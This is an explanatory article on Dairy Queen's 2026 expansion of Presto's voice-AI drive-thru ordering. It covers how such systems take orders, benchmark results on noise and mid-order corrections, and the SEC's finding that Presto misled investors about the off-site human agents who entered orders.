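# Dairy Queen's AI drive-thru ordering: the 2026 expansion and the reaction to it

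## What did Dairy Queen announce, and are its drive-thrus now without people?

Dairy Queen is an American fast-food chain best known for soft-serve ice cream. In 2025 it tested software that talks with drive-thru customers and takes their orders. On April 16, 2026, Dairy Queen and the software's maker, a California company called Presto, announced that the test would spread to some of the chain's independently owned restaurants. Employees at the test restaurants still make the food and hand it through the window. Under the April plan, employees still take the orders too at nearly all of the chain's roughly 3,000 drive-thrus in the US and Canada. Fox News was therefore wrong when it covered the plan five days later under a headline about "drive-thrus without humans".

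The restaurant trade calls this kind of software voice AI. It talks with a customer, works out the order and enters it in the restaurant's point-of-sale system, which prices the order and sends it to the kitchen. Chains want it at the drive-thru because most of them take more orders there than anywhere else, and because order-taking jobs are hard to fill. Stone (2026) explains in *Dairy Queen Extends AI Drive-Thru Testing Across Franchise Locations* that staff turnover is high and training is inconsistent, so service varies a good deal depending on who takes the order.

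Voice AI is still rare at drive-thrus. Intouch Insight, which studies drive-thrus using mystery shoppers (paid visitors who order like ordinary customers and record what happens), reported it at about 4% of fast-food locations in 2024 and 5% in 2025. WIRED gave an early figure of 6% for 2026 in a story that summer.

### One visit, step by step

Without voice AI, an employee wearing a headset greets the driver through a speaker at the menu board, listens to the order and keys it into the till, often while doing another job. At restaurants in the test, the voice AI greets the driver, takes the order and may suggest an extra or a larger size, which the trade calls upselling. It then confirms the order, a step that employees sometimes skip, according to *Dairy Queen to Expand AI Ordering Technology* (2026), an article from NACS, the trade association for convenience and fuel retailers. The software's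 role ends once the order is in the point-of-sale system.

The driver then moves up to the window and pays. Neither company has said that the voice AI handles payment, and nothing in the April coverage suggests it, so presumably an employee takes the money as before. Employees still mix the Blizzard (the chain's thick ice cream blended with sweets or cookies) or cook the burger, check the order against the ticket and hand it to the driver. Stone says the software's purpose is to free staff to cook, hand over food and deal with guests at the window. Kevin Baartman, then Dairy Queen's head of information technology, made the same point more vaguely in the announcement, saying it lets staff "focus on high-value tasks".

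At least one Dairy Queen using the software had a worker at the drive-thru window. Kristen Charpentier told WIRED that when she ordered at a Dairy Queen drive-thru in Cary, North Carolina, the voice at the speaker offered her extra Snickers for her Blizzard. The voice was so pleasant that she grew suspicious, having worked a Dairy Queen drive-thru herself as a teenager. At the window, she asked the worker whether an AI had taken her order, and the worker said yes. Her account covers only one visit to one restaurant.

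Even the ordering step may involve people. When the software can't handle an accent or an unusual request, an employee in the restaurant can take over, which is called a handoff. WIRED found that most chains using voice AI keep an employee on a headset for this. Some vendors, including Presto, have also used off-site agents who listen in and correct or enter orders. *Chatbots at the drive-thru are just the beginning* (2026) reports that the US securities regulator charged Presto in 2025 with making misleading claims about its technology. Neither company has published how often a person steps in at a Dairy Queen.

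### The chain and its supplier

American Dairy Queen Corporation, which made the April announcement, is owned by International Dairy Queen, a Minneapolis company that belongs to the American conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway. The chain had more than 7,700 restaurants in more than 20 countries at the time. Franchisees, independent owners who license the brand and follow the chain's rules, run nearly all of them.

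CX Dive, a trade publication on customer experience, took the US numbers from Dairy Queen's franchise disclosure documents. In 2025, franchisees had about 1,985 Grill & Chill restaurants and 743 Treats stores, which are smaller and have a limited menu. The company operated two of the roughly 2,730 US restaurants.

A chain that owns its restaurants can decide to install new software in all of them. Dairy Queen could try voice AI in its own stores, but any larger rollout has to happen in restaurants that belong to other people. Stone expects those owners to judge the system on whether gains in accuracy, speed and average order size outweigh the cost of installing it. The two companies have not said who pays for the software, or whether Dairy Queen might eventually require it.

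Before it moved into drive-thrus, Presto made tablets on which restaurant customers could pay. It then worked on both tablets and voice AI until 2024, when it dropped the tablets and kept the voice AI. Presto lost its listing on the Nasdaq stock exchange, and the investment firm Metropolitan Partners Group foreclosed on it. In late 2024, a group of investors that included Metropolitan and another firm, Remus Capital, bought the business and renamed it Presto Phoenix. Krishna Gupta, one of the founders, returned as chief executive early in 2026.

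By then Presto had 12 restaurant brands as customers, including Carl's Jr., Hardee's, Taco John's and Fazoli's, and its software ran in hundreds of locations. Gupta said in Restaurant Business' *Presto raises $10M to fuel its AI drive-thru system* that he wanted it in thousands by the end of the year. Dairy Queen was an attractive customer because its drive-thrus alone would meet that goal if they all signed up.

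### What the two companies announced

According to Presto's (2026) version of the short joint release, Dairy Queen "has tested the technology in its corporate stores" and is now extending the pilot to "select franchisees around the country". The partnership has an "initial focus" on the drive-thru, so other uses may follow, but neither company described any. Baartman called the first results "quite promising". The release doesn't include the number of restaurants, their locations, a schedule or any measurements.

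The 2025 test must have been small. If it ran only in corporate stores, and the company operated two US restaurants that year, it covered at most two restaurants in the US. The NACS article, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal story, describes the test sites as "select U.S. locations", which could include a few franchised sites. Dairy Queen has not published a count. The starting date is also somewhat uncertain. WIRED lists Dairy Queen and Presto among the partnerships chains formed during the pandemic-era drive-thru boom, which would mean the two companies were in contact years earlier, but it gives no date, and the other accounts all place the test in 2025.

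Baartman told the Journal he thought the software had done "a good job" of learning the Dairy Queen menu, which was one of the things the company wanted to test. The company also ran it on a day when the chain gave away free ice cream cones. He said the bots handled the lines of cars and "never got crabby" (Roth, 2026, *Dairy Queen is putting an AI chatbot in its drive-thrus*). The giveaway was a fair test of whether the system can handle a crowd, but probably a weaker test of complicated orders if many of those cars had come for the same free cone.

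Dairy Queen also reported a double-digit improvement in customer satisfaction, and Presto reported that about 90% of orders were correct. The satisfaction result is hard for an outsider to interpret without the number of customers asked, the starting score or the method. Presto declined to give CX Dive more specific performance figures.

Most of the numbers about the expansion came from interviews around the release, and they count different things:

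| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| At least 25 | franchisees in the expanded pilot | Presto spokesperson, to CX Dive |
| At least 25 | US states and Canadian provinces, taken together | Presto spokesperson, to CX Dive |
| Several dozen | franchised locations due to get the software in April | Wall Street Journal, in NACS's summary |
| About 3,000 | all Dairy Queen drive-thrus in the US and Canada | Wall Street Journal, in NACS's summary; Presto spokesperson, to CX Dive |

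These figures are broadly consistent, since one franchisee can own several restaurants. If "several dozen" means 36 to 60, the April expansion reached between 1% and 2% of the chain's drive-thrus, so most Dairy Queen customers had little chance of encountering the software. The restaurants were also widely spread, with perhaps one or two franchisees per state or province. That is sensible for a pilot that, according to Stone, is meant to test how the software performs in different regions and store formats.

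Presto, the supplier, intends to put its software in substantially all of the 3,000 drive-thrus eventually, its spokesperson told CX Dive. The rollout would happen in phases, with the first timed for the start of the ice cream season, but Presto gave no date for finishing it. Dairy Queen's own statement was much more reserved. In it, Baartman looked forward only to working with "select franchisee partners". By the summer, WIRED was reporting that Dairy Queen itself was putting the technology in 25 states and planned to bring it to all its restaurants eventually. The 25 looks like April's number with the provinces left out, and "all restaurants" is a wider target than the drive-thrus Presto had named.

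### How "an AI takes the order" became "without humans"

On the day of the announcement, The Independent put upselling in its headline, *Fast-food chain to deploy AI chatbots to encourage customers to order more* (2026). Roth's story in The Verge described a chatbot in the drive-thrus, and the trade press described ordering technology and a longer test. All of these are fair descriptions of the plan, though the companies had left upselling out of their quotes and let the Journal report it.

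*Dairy Queen's new drive-thrus without humans spark backlash by frustrated customers* (McGreal, 2026), published by Fox News on April 21, begins by reporting that people may soon order their Blizzards from an AI voice assistant "instead of a human employee". That is accurate, because the sentence refers only to the employee who would have taken the order. The headline doesn't mention ordering, so "without humans" describes the whole drive-thru. The word "new" adds to the effect by suggesting a different kind of building, when Dairy Queen was adding software to existing restaurants.

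The rest of the article doesn't support the larger claim. McGreal describes an automated ordering system and quotes Gupta on "a smooth human-AI waltz", which implies that a human is still involved. One photograph shows Dairy Queen employees at work near a drive-thru window, which conflicts with the headline. However, it is a news agency picture that may well predate the software, so it isn't evidence about the restaurants in the pilot. The backlash in the story consists of social media users' complaints about ordering from a machine, and none of the people quoted reports a restaurant without staff.

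Presto's larger ambitions are weak support for the headline. The company's description of itself at the foot of the release lists lower labor costs among the benefits of its products and "end-to-end automation" as a goal. That goal is a supplier's hope for the whole industry, and neither company connected it to anything happening at Dairy Queen. In August 2025, Gupta told Business Insider (2025) that he expected no human operators to be taking orders at drive-thrus within three years, but that forecast covers only order-taking and runs to 2028. Automating the rest of the restaurant is much harder. WIRED notes that many chains would love to replace cashiers and cooks with robots but have found it extraordinarily difficult.

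In April 2026, the software was going into a few dozen restaurants, and the companies had not said how often employees had to step in. The headline's "without humans" was therefore too strong, even if it meant only "without human order-takers", which would be closer to the truth.

### The rollout since April

Charpentier's order in Cary shows that the software was working in at least one North Carolina drive-thru by the summer. As of early December 2026, neither Dairy Queen nor Presto appears to have published the number of restaurants using it or any results from the franchised locations. It is not publicly known whether all of the several dozen restaurants planned for April went live, or whether any franchisee has since dropped out.

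In July, International Dairy Queen named Phil Crawford as its chief technology officer, to succeed Baartman, who had spoken for the project and was due to retire later in the year. Crawford had earlier run technology at several restaurant companies, including CKE Restaurants, whose Carl's Jr. and Hardee's chains now use Presto. QSR Web's *Dairy Queen hires Phil Crawford to lead global retail technology* (2026) quotes him on building a single commerce system for every way of ordering, including the drive-thru. He did not mention voice AI there, but people starting a job tend to talk in general terms, so little can be inferred from the omission.

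In September, Presto raised $10 million from investors linked to Remus Capital and other existing investors, in addition to the $10 million it had raised in January. QSR Web's *Presto raises $10M to expand drive-thru Voice AI technology* (2026) reports expanded deployments with existing customers and launches with new ones, but doesn't name Dairy Queen among them or give a total number of locations. The funding shows that investors were still willing to finance Presto's growth, but not that the Dairy Queen pilot had grown. With less than a month left in 2026, Presto has not announced that it reached the thousands of restaurants Gupta wanted by the end of the year.

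## How does a voice AI take an order?

Voice ordering systems usually use a chain of separate programs. One cleans up the sound from the microphone, the next turns speech into text, another works out the order and enters it in the till, and the last speaks the reply. Each program depends on the one before it, so a misheard word can put the wrong item on the kitchen screen. Presto hasn't published its internal design, but its software probably follows similar steps, since other suppliers and speech researchers have described the same basic process.

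Suppose a driver at a Dairy Queen says, "Two medium Oreo Blizzards, actually make one small, and a chicken strip basket, no gravy." An experienced employee would follow this easily, but software has to handle a correction that applies to only one of two identical items, a basket with some details missing, and something to leave off.

### From the microphone to text

A sensor first detects the car. Many drive-thrus use a loop of wire under the lane, which responds to the car's metal and also sets off a chime in the employees' headsets. The voice AI then greets the driver. At Lee's Famous Recipe Chicken, an American chain that uses voice AI from Hi Auto, the greeting is a short recording, according to Intel's *Lee’s Famous Reinvents the Drive-Thru*. A recording can start as soon as a car pulls up, before the system has any speech to process.

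The microphone at the menu board picks up the driver along with the engine, the passengers, the car stereo and the AI's own voice from the loudspeaker. The AI's voice is the easiest to remove because the system has an exact copy of what it is playing and can subtract it, a technique called echo cancellation. This doesn't work on the car stereo because the restaurant has no copy of that signal.

Filters can weaken steady sounds such as an idling engine. If the menu board has several microphones, the system can also use beamforming to strengthen sound from the driver's window relative to sound from elsewhere. The driver's voice reaches each microphone at a slightly different moment, so the system lines up the signals before adding them together. Both techniques are common preparation for speech recognition, according to *Loudspeaker Beamforming to Enhance Speech Recognition Performance of Voice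 Driven Applications* (2025), but recognition in bad acoustic conditions is still "not always satisfactory". One reason is that developers have usually trained recognition systems on clean recordings.

The system also has to detect when the driver starts and stops speaking. The hands-free writing tool in *StepWrite* (2025) uses a typical setup. A voice activity detector picks out the stretches of audio that contain a human voice, and the tool sends them to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to be transcribed.

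It is hard to tell when a driver has finished ordering. The driver may pause for half a second after "Blizzards" before saying "actually" and correcting the order. If the software treats that pause as the end, it will talk over the correction, but always waiting a full second slows down every exchange and the line of cars.

Researchers usually score the resulting text by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or added words divided by the number of words spoken. *StarDrinks* (2026) tested the large version of Whisper on spoken drink orders without first training it on them. The word error rate was 9.2% in English and 22.9% in Korean. At the English rate, a 15-word order would contain one or two errors on average. Software tuned to one chain's menu should do better, since it can favor "Blizzard" over similar-sounding words that customers are unlikely to say at a Dairy Queen.

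The word error rate is only a rough guide to whether the customer gets the right food. If the software drops either "and" or "no" from the example, the error rate is 1 in 15, or about 7%, but only dropping "no" makes the order wrong, by adding gravy the customer didn't want.

### From text to an order

The next program, usually a large language model in newer systems, turns the text into a structured order with a slot for each detail. *StarDrinks* uses slots for things like the number of drinks, the type of coffee bean and the amount of caramel drizzle. A Blizzard needs at least a flavor, a size and a quantity. Neither Dairy Queen nor Presto has published the format their system uses, but a simplified version of the example would develop like this:

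| The driver's words | Draft order afterwards | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Two medium Oreo Blizzards" | 2 medium Oreo Blizzards | Noise covers "two", and the software enters one |
| "actually make one small" | 1 medium Oreo Blizzard; 1 small Oreo Blizzard | The software adds a small Blizzard to the first two, or makes both of them small |
| "and a chicken strip basket" | 1 medium Oreo Blizzard; 1 small Oreo Blizzard; 1 chicken strip basket, size and dip unknown | The software fills in a standard size without asking |
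| "no gravy" | 1 medium Oreo Blizzard; 1 small Oreo Blizzard; 1 chicken strip basket without gravy, size unknown | The software misses "no", or removes every dip when the driver wanted a different one |

The correction is probably the hardest part. The software could transcribe "actually make one small" perfectly and still get the order wrong, because it has to infer what "one" refers to. The driver almost certainly means one of the two Blizzards, but software that treats each phrase as a new request would add a third.

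Corrections become harder once the software has started acting on the original request. *Joi-Bench-Task* (November 2026) tested how five voice agents (AI systems that talk and carry out tasks) coped when a user changed a request while earlier tasks were still open. Three of the five succeeded on at most 30% of the changes. Resizing a Blizzard is much simpler than most of the changes tested. A drive-thru system can also avoid part of the problem by keeping the order as a draft until the driver confirms it, though this helps less if the kitchen starts cooking before then.

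The software must also match each item to something the restaurant sells. At the burger chain Wendy's, the system had to recognize that a customer asking for a milkshake wanted a Frosty, the chain's frozen dessert (Fortune, 2024). A similar rule for Blizzards would cause errors at Dairy Queen, because the chain also sells ordinary shakes and a driver who asks for an Oreo shake may want one.

Menus differ between Dairy Queen locations too. The example order makes sense at a Grill & Chill restaurant, but a Treats store with a limited menu may not sell chicken. Franchisees can also have different prices and local specials. Stock changes during the day. If a store runs out of Oreos, the software will keep taking orders for Oreo Blizzards until somebody marks them as unavailable in a system it can read.

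Finally, the software sends the order to the point-of-sale system, or till, using its codes for each item, size and change. "No gravy" must be entered as a change to the basket so that it prints on the right line of the kitchen ticket. If the till has no code for a request, the software can't enter it, even if it understood the driver. Restaurant Dive describes how Presto connected its voice AI at the Mexican-style chain Taco John's to the existing till and kitchen software, which came from a company called Qu.

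### The read-back, the upsell and the voice

Reading the order back gives the driver a chance to catch mistakes. In the example, the voice AI would say something like "One medium and one small Oreo Blizzard, and a chicken strip basket with no gravy". It would also ask about the size of the basket if it hadn't already. Many drive-thrus also show the order on a screen, called a confirmation board.

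A read-back is only useful if it matches the order the software has entered in the till. *MSI-Bench* (2026) includes a test in which one model's reply and order differed. Two people were sharing a takeout order. One wanted steamed sea bass without peanuts, and the other wanted kung pao chicken, which normally contains them. OpenAI's GPT-Audio entered the order correctly. MiMo-Audio 7B, a smaller model, matched each person with the right dish in its reply, but the order it submitted swapped the dishes and removed peanuts from both. A customer who heard that reply would have had no reason to object. This is one example, but it suggests that the read-back should come from the order in the till and not from the model's memory of the conversation.

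The software can upsell before or after the read-back. Presto's product page lists suggestions based on what is already in the order, the season or time of day, and possible upgrades to an item. The example driver might be offered a drink with the chicken. Offering a larger Blizzard would be strange when the driver has just asked for a smaller one, so the software needs to take the correction into account here as well. Presto's home page, *Drive-thru voice automation leader*, gives an upsell offer rate of "up to 88%". Each offer also adds an exchange that the software can misunderstand, and a reply like "Sure, for one of them" is harder to process than "no, thanks".

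Text-to-speech software then turns the written reply into a synthetic voice. It can speak the first words before the rest of the reply arrives, which shortens the silence after the driver stops talking.

### One model from speech to speech

A newer design replaces most of the chain with a single model that takes in and produces sound. It can use information that a transcript leaves out, such as a hesitant tone or a pitch that rises as if the driver has more to say. It can also respond faster, because it doesn't have to wait for one program to finish before the next begins. Some of these models are full-duplex, meaning they can listen while they talk. If the driver says "actually" during the read-back, a full-duplex model can stop and take in the change.

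Speed matters more in speech than in writing, where a delay of a few seconds is hardly noticeable. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) notes that some earlier systems that chained speech and language models could carry out tasks but were better suited to offline processing than to live conversation. It tests voice agents on speech with natural hesitations and corrections, which many earlier tests lacked because they used synthetic audio or one-step tasks. It also describes an open challenge for testing, which is how to undo part of a task already under way when a speaker changes something mid-sentence. The Blizzard correction is a similar problem.

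Mistakes can be harder to trace in a single speech-to-speech model. If a customer asks for no gravy and gets it anyway, an engineer looking at a system of separate programs can check the transcript to see whether speech recognition missed the word "no" or a later program ignored it. A speech-to-speech model may not leave as clear a record. It also still needs to produce a structured order, because the till needs item codes and the order has to match the restaurant's menu.

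Presto has not said which design it uses. It uses another company's synthetic voices, which suggests but does not confirm a chain with a separate program for speaking.

### Noise, accents and passengers

Besides the menu, Dairy Queen used its first tests to check whether Presto's system could handle background noise and differences in how customers speak, according to Stone. In Speech Technology's *Presto Launches Phone Ordering Business Unit*, Gee Lefevre, then Presto's chief executive, called phone ordering "much simpler" than the drive-thru. This is plausible because a phone sits close to the caller's mouth, while a menu board has to pick up a voice through a car window.

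Engine noise may be only a minor problem for a voice AI. *Oído* (2026), a paper that presents speech recognition for a $5 chip, tested the effect of noise by adding recordings of it to 300 clips of clear speech. When the speech was only about three times as powerful as the noise, car noise raised the word error rate by less than 0.3 percentage points. Kitchen and living-room noise added roughly 1 to 2 points. Cafeteria noise, which includes other people talking, added 4.7 to 6.0 points, more than doubling the original error rate of 2.5% to 3.5%.

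That makes sense, because an engine's hum is easier to tell apart from speech than another voice is. At a drive-thru, children in the back seat or a talk show on the radio may therefore interfere more than the engine. But the researchers mixed the sounds on a computer, and a diesel truck next to an outdoor microphone could be much worse than the car noise in their recordings.

*Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) also found little effect from noise in a small trial where one person spoke to a conversation robot from about a meter away. The software got 6.7% of characters wrong in quiet conditions and 7.2% with loud background noise from loudspeakers. The error rate was 7.9% with a hand-held microphone, which should have been the easiest condition, so differences this small could easily be chance. The trial had only one speaker, so it didn't test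 different accents.

Getting the words right is only part of the job, and tests of complete tasks look much less favorable. In *τ-Voice* (2026), published in March, researchers gave customer-service tasks to voice agents from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and compared them with models working in text:

| System and conditions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, in text | 85% |
| GPT-4.1, in text | 54% |
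| Best voice agent, clear sound and American accents | 51% |
| Best voice agent, background noise, varied accents and natural turn-taking | 38% |

In clear sound, the best voice agent, from xAI, scored 34 points below GPT-5, and it lost about 12 more when the researchers added noise. Its score in clear sound was almost as high as that of GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason step by step before answering. This suggests that much of the gap has little to do with hearing. A voice agent has to reply almost immediately, so it has less time to work through a problem.

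These percentages aren't reliable estimates for a drive-thru, because a fast-food order is narrower than most customer-service problems and newer voice models have probably improved since March. The test also changed noise, accents and turn-taking together, so the 12-point drop doesn't show how much any one of them matters.

*Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) identifies a gap in this research. Speech recognition tests don't show whether an agent completes its task, and results from task-completion tests may not apply to other kinds of noise and conversation. A restaurant chain would therefore need to test whether an agent completes orders at its own menu boards.

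Some customers also change languages partway through an order. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that the voice AI at Checkers & Rally's, a burger chain, can follow a driver who starts in English and switches to Spanish. The software has to keep the same draft order when the language changes, so offering a choice of language at the start isn't enough.

### When an employee takes over

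A handoff can start when the software can't handle a request. Hi Auto's system, for example, switches over automatically if a customer asks an unrelated question or wants something that isn't on the menu, according to Intel's description of the Lee's restaurants. Asking "Do you have a restroom?" would trigger the switch.

Other handoffs depend on a threshold that the supplier can set. Speech recognition can give its output a confidence score, and the system can call an employee when the score is too low or when the driver has had to repeat something two or three times. A driver can also ask for a person, or an employee listening on a headset can break in.

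The threshold for calling an employee is a compromise. If the software calls too readily, the employee is constantly interrupted and the restaurant saves little work. If it rarely calls, more wrong orders reach the kitchen. The most dangerous mistakes are wrong orders that the software rates as likely to be correct. A system that misread "make one small" and entered three Blizzards might not call an employee, because three Blizzards is a normal order. Only the driver could then catch the mistake, during the read-back.

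### What Presto has documented

Presto has published the most detail about menus. Its product page describes a feature called Menu Unification, which converts menu data from different restaurants into one central format. Presto says a chain doesn't have to standardize its menus beforehand and can update many locations at once after the conversion. This would be useful at Dairy Queen because its menus vary. In the April announcement, Krishna Gupta listed "complex menu integrations" among the work Presto had done with the chain. Neither company explained what made them complex or how the software tracks which items a store has run out of.

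Presto's product page also advertises ordering in multiple languages, without naming them, and greetings that change with the time of day. It lists several ways to divide the work between the AI and off-site agents. Presto offers these features to restaurants in general, and neither company has said which languages or staffing arrangement the Dairy Queen pilot uses.

In September 2025, Presto announced that it had begun using the newest synthetic voices from ElevenLabs in its drive-thrus (Presto, 2025). Presto said customers love the voices but gave no measurements. ElevenLabs' chief executive is an investor in Presto, according to a January 2026 release on Business Wire, so the two companies' praise for each other isn't independent. A more natural voice can make the conversation more pleasant, as Charpentier found in Cary, but it doesn't help the software understand an order. Neither company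 has confirmed that the voice she heard came from ElevenLabs.

Presto has also announced a partnership with Bluejay, which tests voice agents with simulated customers. These can have different accents, moods and background noise, according to Bluejay's launch post on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator. The idea came from restaurant ordering, where Bluejay's founders had been spending ten to twelve hours testing a single phone agent by hand, according to Agora, which sells software for live audio.

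Presto could use such a tool to run the Blizzard order hundreds of times, with different pauses and corrections, after every software change. The tool would be less useful for finding a faulty microphone at one restaurant. Bluejay claims in its Y Combinator profile that most drive-through fast-food chains use its product, but doesn't name them there.

The third partner is Toast, which makes point-of-sale systems for restaurants. QSR Web reported the partnership in September 2026 without technical details. A ready-made connection to Toast's widely used system could save Presto from building a separate connection for each owner, although it isn't publicly known whether any Dairy Queen restaurants in the pilot use Toast.

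Presto says its system installs "in just a few hours" and connects to the restaurant's existing till, speaker and confirmation board. Preparing the restaurant can take longer. In a guide for restaurants, Toast (2026) lists menu data, acoustics, the network and the till connection among the things an owner must prepare for AI ordering.

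## How much of the order-taking is still done by people?

Nobody outside Dairy Queen and Presto knows how often a person helps with the chain's voice AI orders. The question arises mainly because in early 2023, workers abroad, mostly in the Philippines and India, entered every order that Presto's own software handled. At the time, Presto was telling investors that its product eliminated human order-taking. Presto's software and ownership have changed since then, so figures from that time are a poor guide to how often people help with Dairy Queen's orders today.

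### Handoffs and off-site agents

A driver will usually notice when the software hands an order to an employee, because the voice changes and the employee may ask the driver to repeat part of it. The handoff also interrupts the employee's other work, which the restaurant wanted the software to prevent. Mystery shoppers can hear handoffs too, so independent counts of them exist.

An off-site agent is much harder to notice because the customer never hears the agent speak. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes Presto's system in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the order that settled its case against the company. In the software that Presto began installing in September 2022, speech recognition transcribed the customer's words for an agent abroad. The agent entered the order, and the software read the confirmation aloud to the customer.

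If a customer said "actually make one small", the human agent would have worked out which Blizzard to change. The software handled speech recognition and spoken replies, and the agent interpreted what the customer meant. To the customer, this would have sounded like a fully automated order, perhaps with a slightly longer pause.

Agents may also do much less, only watching the software fill in an order and correcting it when something goes wrong. A count of "orders with human help" therefore depends on whether it includes orders that an agent checked but didn't change.

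### What Presto told investors

Rajat Suri founded Presto in 2008, according to the University of Waterloo's *Grad's restaurant tech company Presto goes public* (2022). Presto still made most of its revenue from tablets in November 2021, when it agreed to merge with Ventoux, a company set up to take another business public. Presto wanted investors to see it as a fast-growing AI company, but it didn't yet have its own voice AI ready to install in restaurants.

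The SEC found that every Presto Voice unit in commercial use from November 2021 to September 2022 ran on Hi Auto's technology. These units were at restaurants belonging to Checkers, Presto's largest voice customer. Presto nevertheless called the speech recognition "our technology" in investor documents. A January 2022 press release mentioned Hi Auto once, as a development partner, but the SEC considered this inadequate because it didn't explain how much Presto relied on Hi Auto.

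Presto started building its own voice AI in early 2022 and began installing it that September. The merger closed that month, and a related sale of shares brought Presto about $49.8 million. Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed in five investor filings that its product eliminated human order-taking, but its own software couldn't complete an order without a human agent at the time.

In October 2022, a Presto executive told colleagues not to use the term "automation rate" with customers because it wrongly implied that nobody was supervising. Three months later, another executive objected that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95% to investors without disclosing that the AI was "doing NONE of the work".

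In June 2023, Presto began testing a more advanced version that could complete some orders without an agent. Agents still entered about 70% of the orders at the test restaurants through at least December. Most of the other restaurants using Presto's own technology kept the older version, in which agents entered every order.

Presto first told investors about the off-site agents in October 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation. In November, it added in its *Prospectus Supplement* (2023) that "over 70%" of orders needed an agent. Bloomberg reported the figure in December, and other outlets reprinted the story, including The Star under the headline *AI-powered drive-thru is actually run almost entirely by humans* (2023).

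The 70% figure made Presto's software look more capable than it was. Many readers of the November filing would have taken it as the average for the whole business. On December 14, Presto explained that the figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the advanced version, and that people helped with 100% of orders at the other restaurants using Presto's own technology.

### How a 95% rate fits with 70% human entry

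Presto's preferred measure was the non-intervention rate, which its December filing, *Form 8-K* (2023), defines as how often the system processes an order without restaurant staff having to take over. Work by off-site agents doesn't count as intervention, so an order typed in entirely by an agent in the Philippines is still "non-intervention" if nobody in the restaurant has to help.

Suppose a restaurant takes 100 orders and has a non-intervention rate of 95%:

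| Out of 100 orders | Advanced version, late 2023 | Original version |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant staff take over | 5 | 5 |
| Orders that count as "non-intervention" | 95 | 95 |
| An off-site agent enters the order | 70 | 100 |
| Nobody enters the order or takes it over | 25 to 30 | 0 |

The bottom row is a range because the five handoffs may overlap with the 70 orders that agents entered. The software completed 30 orders if all five handoffs were among those 70, and 25 if none were. Agents also watched the orders that the software entered and stood ready to correct them.

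The 95% in this example is generous, because Presto reported an average of 85% across the restaurants using its own technology, and only some reached 95% or more. At 85%, staff would take over 15 of every 100 orders, leaving 15 to 30 that the advanced version entered without either kind of help. These combinations are only illustrations, because the filing doesn't give a separate non-intervention rate for the restaurants testing that version.

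The non-intervention rate is useful to a restaurant owner who wants to know how often the crew will have to step in, but it is a bad measure of what the software can do. Presto could raise the rate by hiring more or better agents, without improving the AI. Presto added to the confusion by also calling the rate "automated order completion". A stock analyst covering the company told the SEC's investigators, in effect, that both terms had seemed to mean orders completed without any human help.

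Presto weakened its advertising claims as the facts came out. In August 2023, it said its software took more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*. Presto's website later said up to 95% "without any restaurant staff intervention" and mentioned "advanced human supervision". The later claim ruled out help only from the restaurant's employees.

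Other suppliers' figures need the same care. Intel reports that Hi Auto's system completed more than 94% of orders "on its own" in a pilot at Lee's Famous Recipe Chicken. But a one-page company description from Hi Auto (2024) lists "human oversight" as part of its service, and the SEC found that Presto's executives knew human agents supported Hi Auto's technology to some extent. Arc, a newer competitor, says it gets more than 95% of orders right on its own, according to *The next wave of AI drive-thrus is here* (Lazarus, 2026). That may well mean no human help of any kind, but a buyer should confirm this with Arc.

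The voice AI at Checkers & Rally's takes 1.1 million orders a month. PYMNTS reported in December 2026 that the share needing help from restaurant staff had fallen by half since January. That helps the staff, but it doesn't show whether the software improved or whether someone outside the restaurant did more of the work.

### What the settlement did

The SEC announced the settlement on January 14, 2025. It found that Presto had broken a law against obtaining money from investors through untrue or misleading statements, as well as rules on company reports. Negligence is enough to break that law, so the finding doesn't mean Presto intended to deceive anyone. The SEC also found that Presto had no established process for checking its regular reports to investors, and that nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy.

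Presto agreed to an order to stop violating these rules, without admitting or denying the findings. It paid no civil penalty. In its summary, the SEC (2025) attributed this to Presto's cooperation and the corrections it had made, and in the order it said it had also considered the company's financial condition. The SEC didn't charge any executives in the order.

The case was about what Presto told investors. The order doesn't forbid off-site agents or require restaurants to tell customers about them. Presto could have kept using agents for every drive-thru order, as long as it described them accurately to investors.

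### Pure AI and the new company

Presto had a financial reason to reduce its use of agents even without the investigation. In November 2023, it was close to making a profit on each restaurant, before company-wide costs, and expected to do so once half of all orders needed no agent. It hoped to raise that share to 70% by the end of 2024.

In May 2024, Presto (2024) announced a version called Pure AI, which had no off-site agents. If the software couldn't complete an order, it transferred the customer to an employee in the restaurant. Gee Lefevre, then Presto's interim chief executive, told Restaurant Business (*Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*) that the company had changed the software's confidence settings so that it would continue further before handing off an order.

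Lefevre argued that off-site agents stepped in too early, so the software never attempted the unusual orders and had less chance to learn from them. Presto warned the test restaurants that Pure AI would probably perform worse at first. Lefevre later said its efficiency was "significantly higher" than that of the version with agents, but declined to give numbers.

The non-intervention rate is easier to understand with Pure AI. It uses no agents, so the software enters every order that staff don't take over. The disadvantage is that all the software's failures now either interrupt the crew or result in wrong orders. Pure AI was still in a live test when Presto announced it, and the company doesn't appear to have published how many restaurants later adopted it.

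In February 2024, Presto warned of "substantial doubt" about its future. That December, investors led by Remus Capital bought its assets. They put in $18 million, as Mira (2025) reports in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*. The new company, Presto Phoenix, kept the team, customers and product.

Krishna Gupta, the current chief executive, was interim chief executive of the old company in 2023, as well as its chairman and largest shareholder, Restaurant Business reported when Suri left. Gupta also founded Remus Capital, according to Presto's *The Return of Co-founder Krishna Gupta as CEO, Marking A Successful Q1* (2026).

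In November 2023, the old Presto company aimed to be in 2,610 restaurants by the end of 2025, but in early 2026 Presto was only in hundreds. That shortfall is relevant when judging the new company's growth targets.

The SEC's order came a month after the sale and names only the old company, Presto Automation. The sale also made Presto's use of human agents harder to track. Investors learned about the agents from reports Presto Automation had to file as a public company. Presto Phoenix is private and doesn't publish such reports.

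### What is known about 2026

Gupta probably used "human-AI waltz" in the April announcement to mean restaurant staff working with AI, though the phrase could also describe off-site agents. Presto had earlier used it for crew members and AI systems working together in *Advice for Taco Bell* (2025), a blog post about a competitor's difficulties. The phrase neither confirms nor rules out off-site agents at Dairy Queen.

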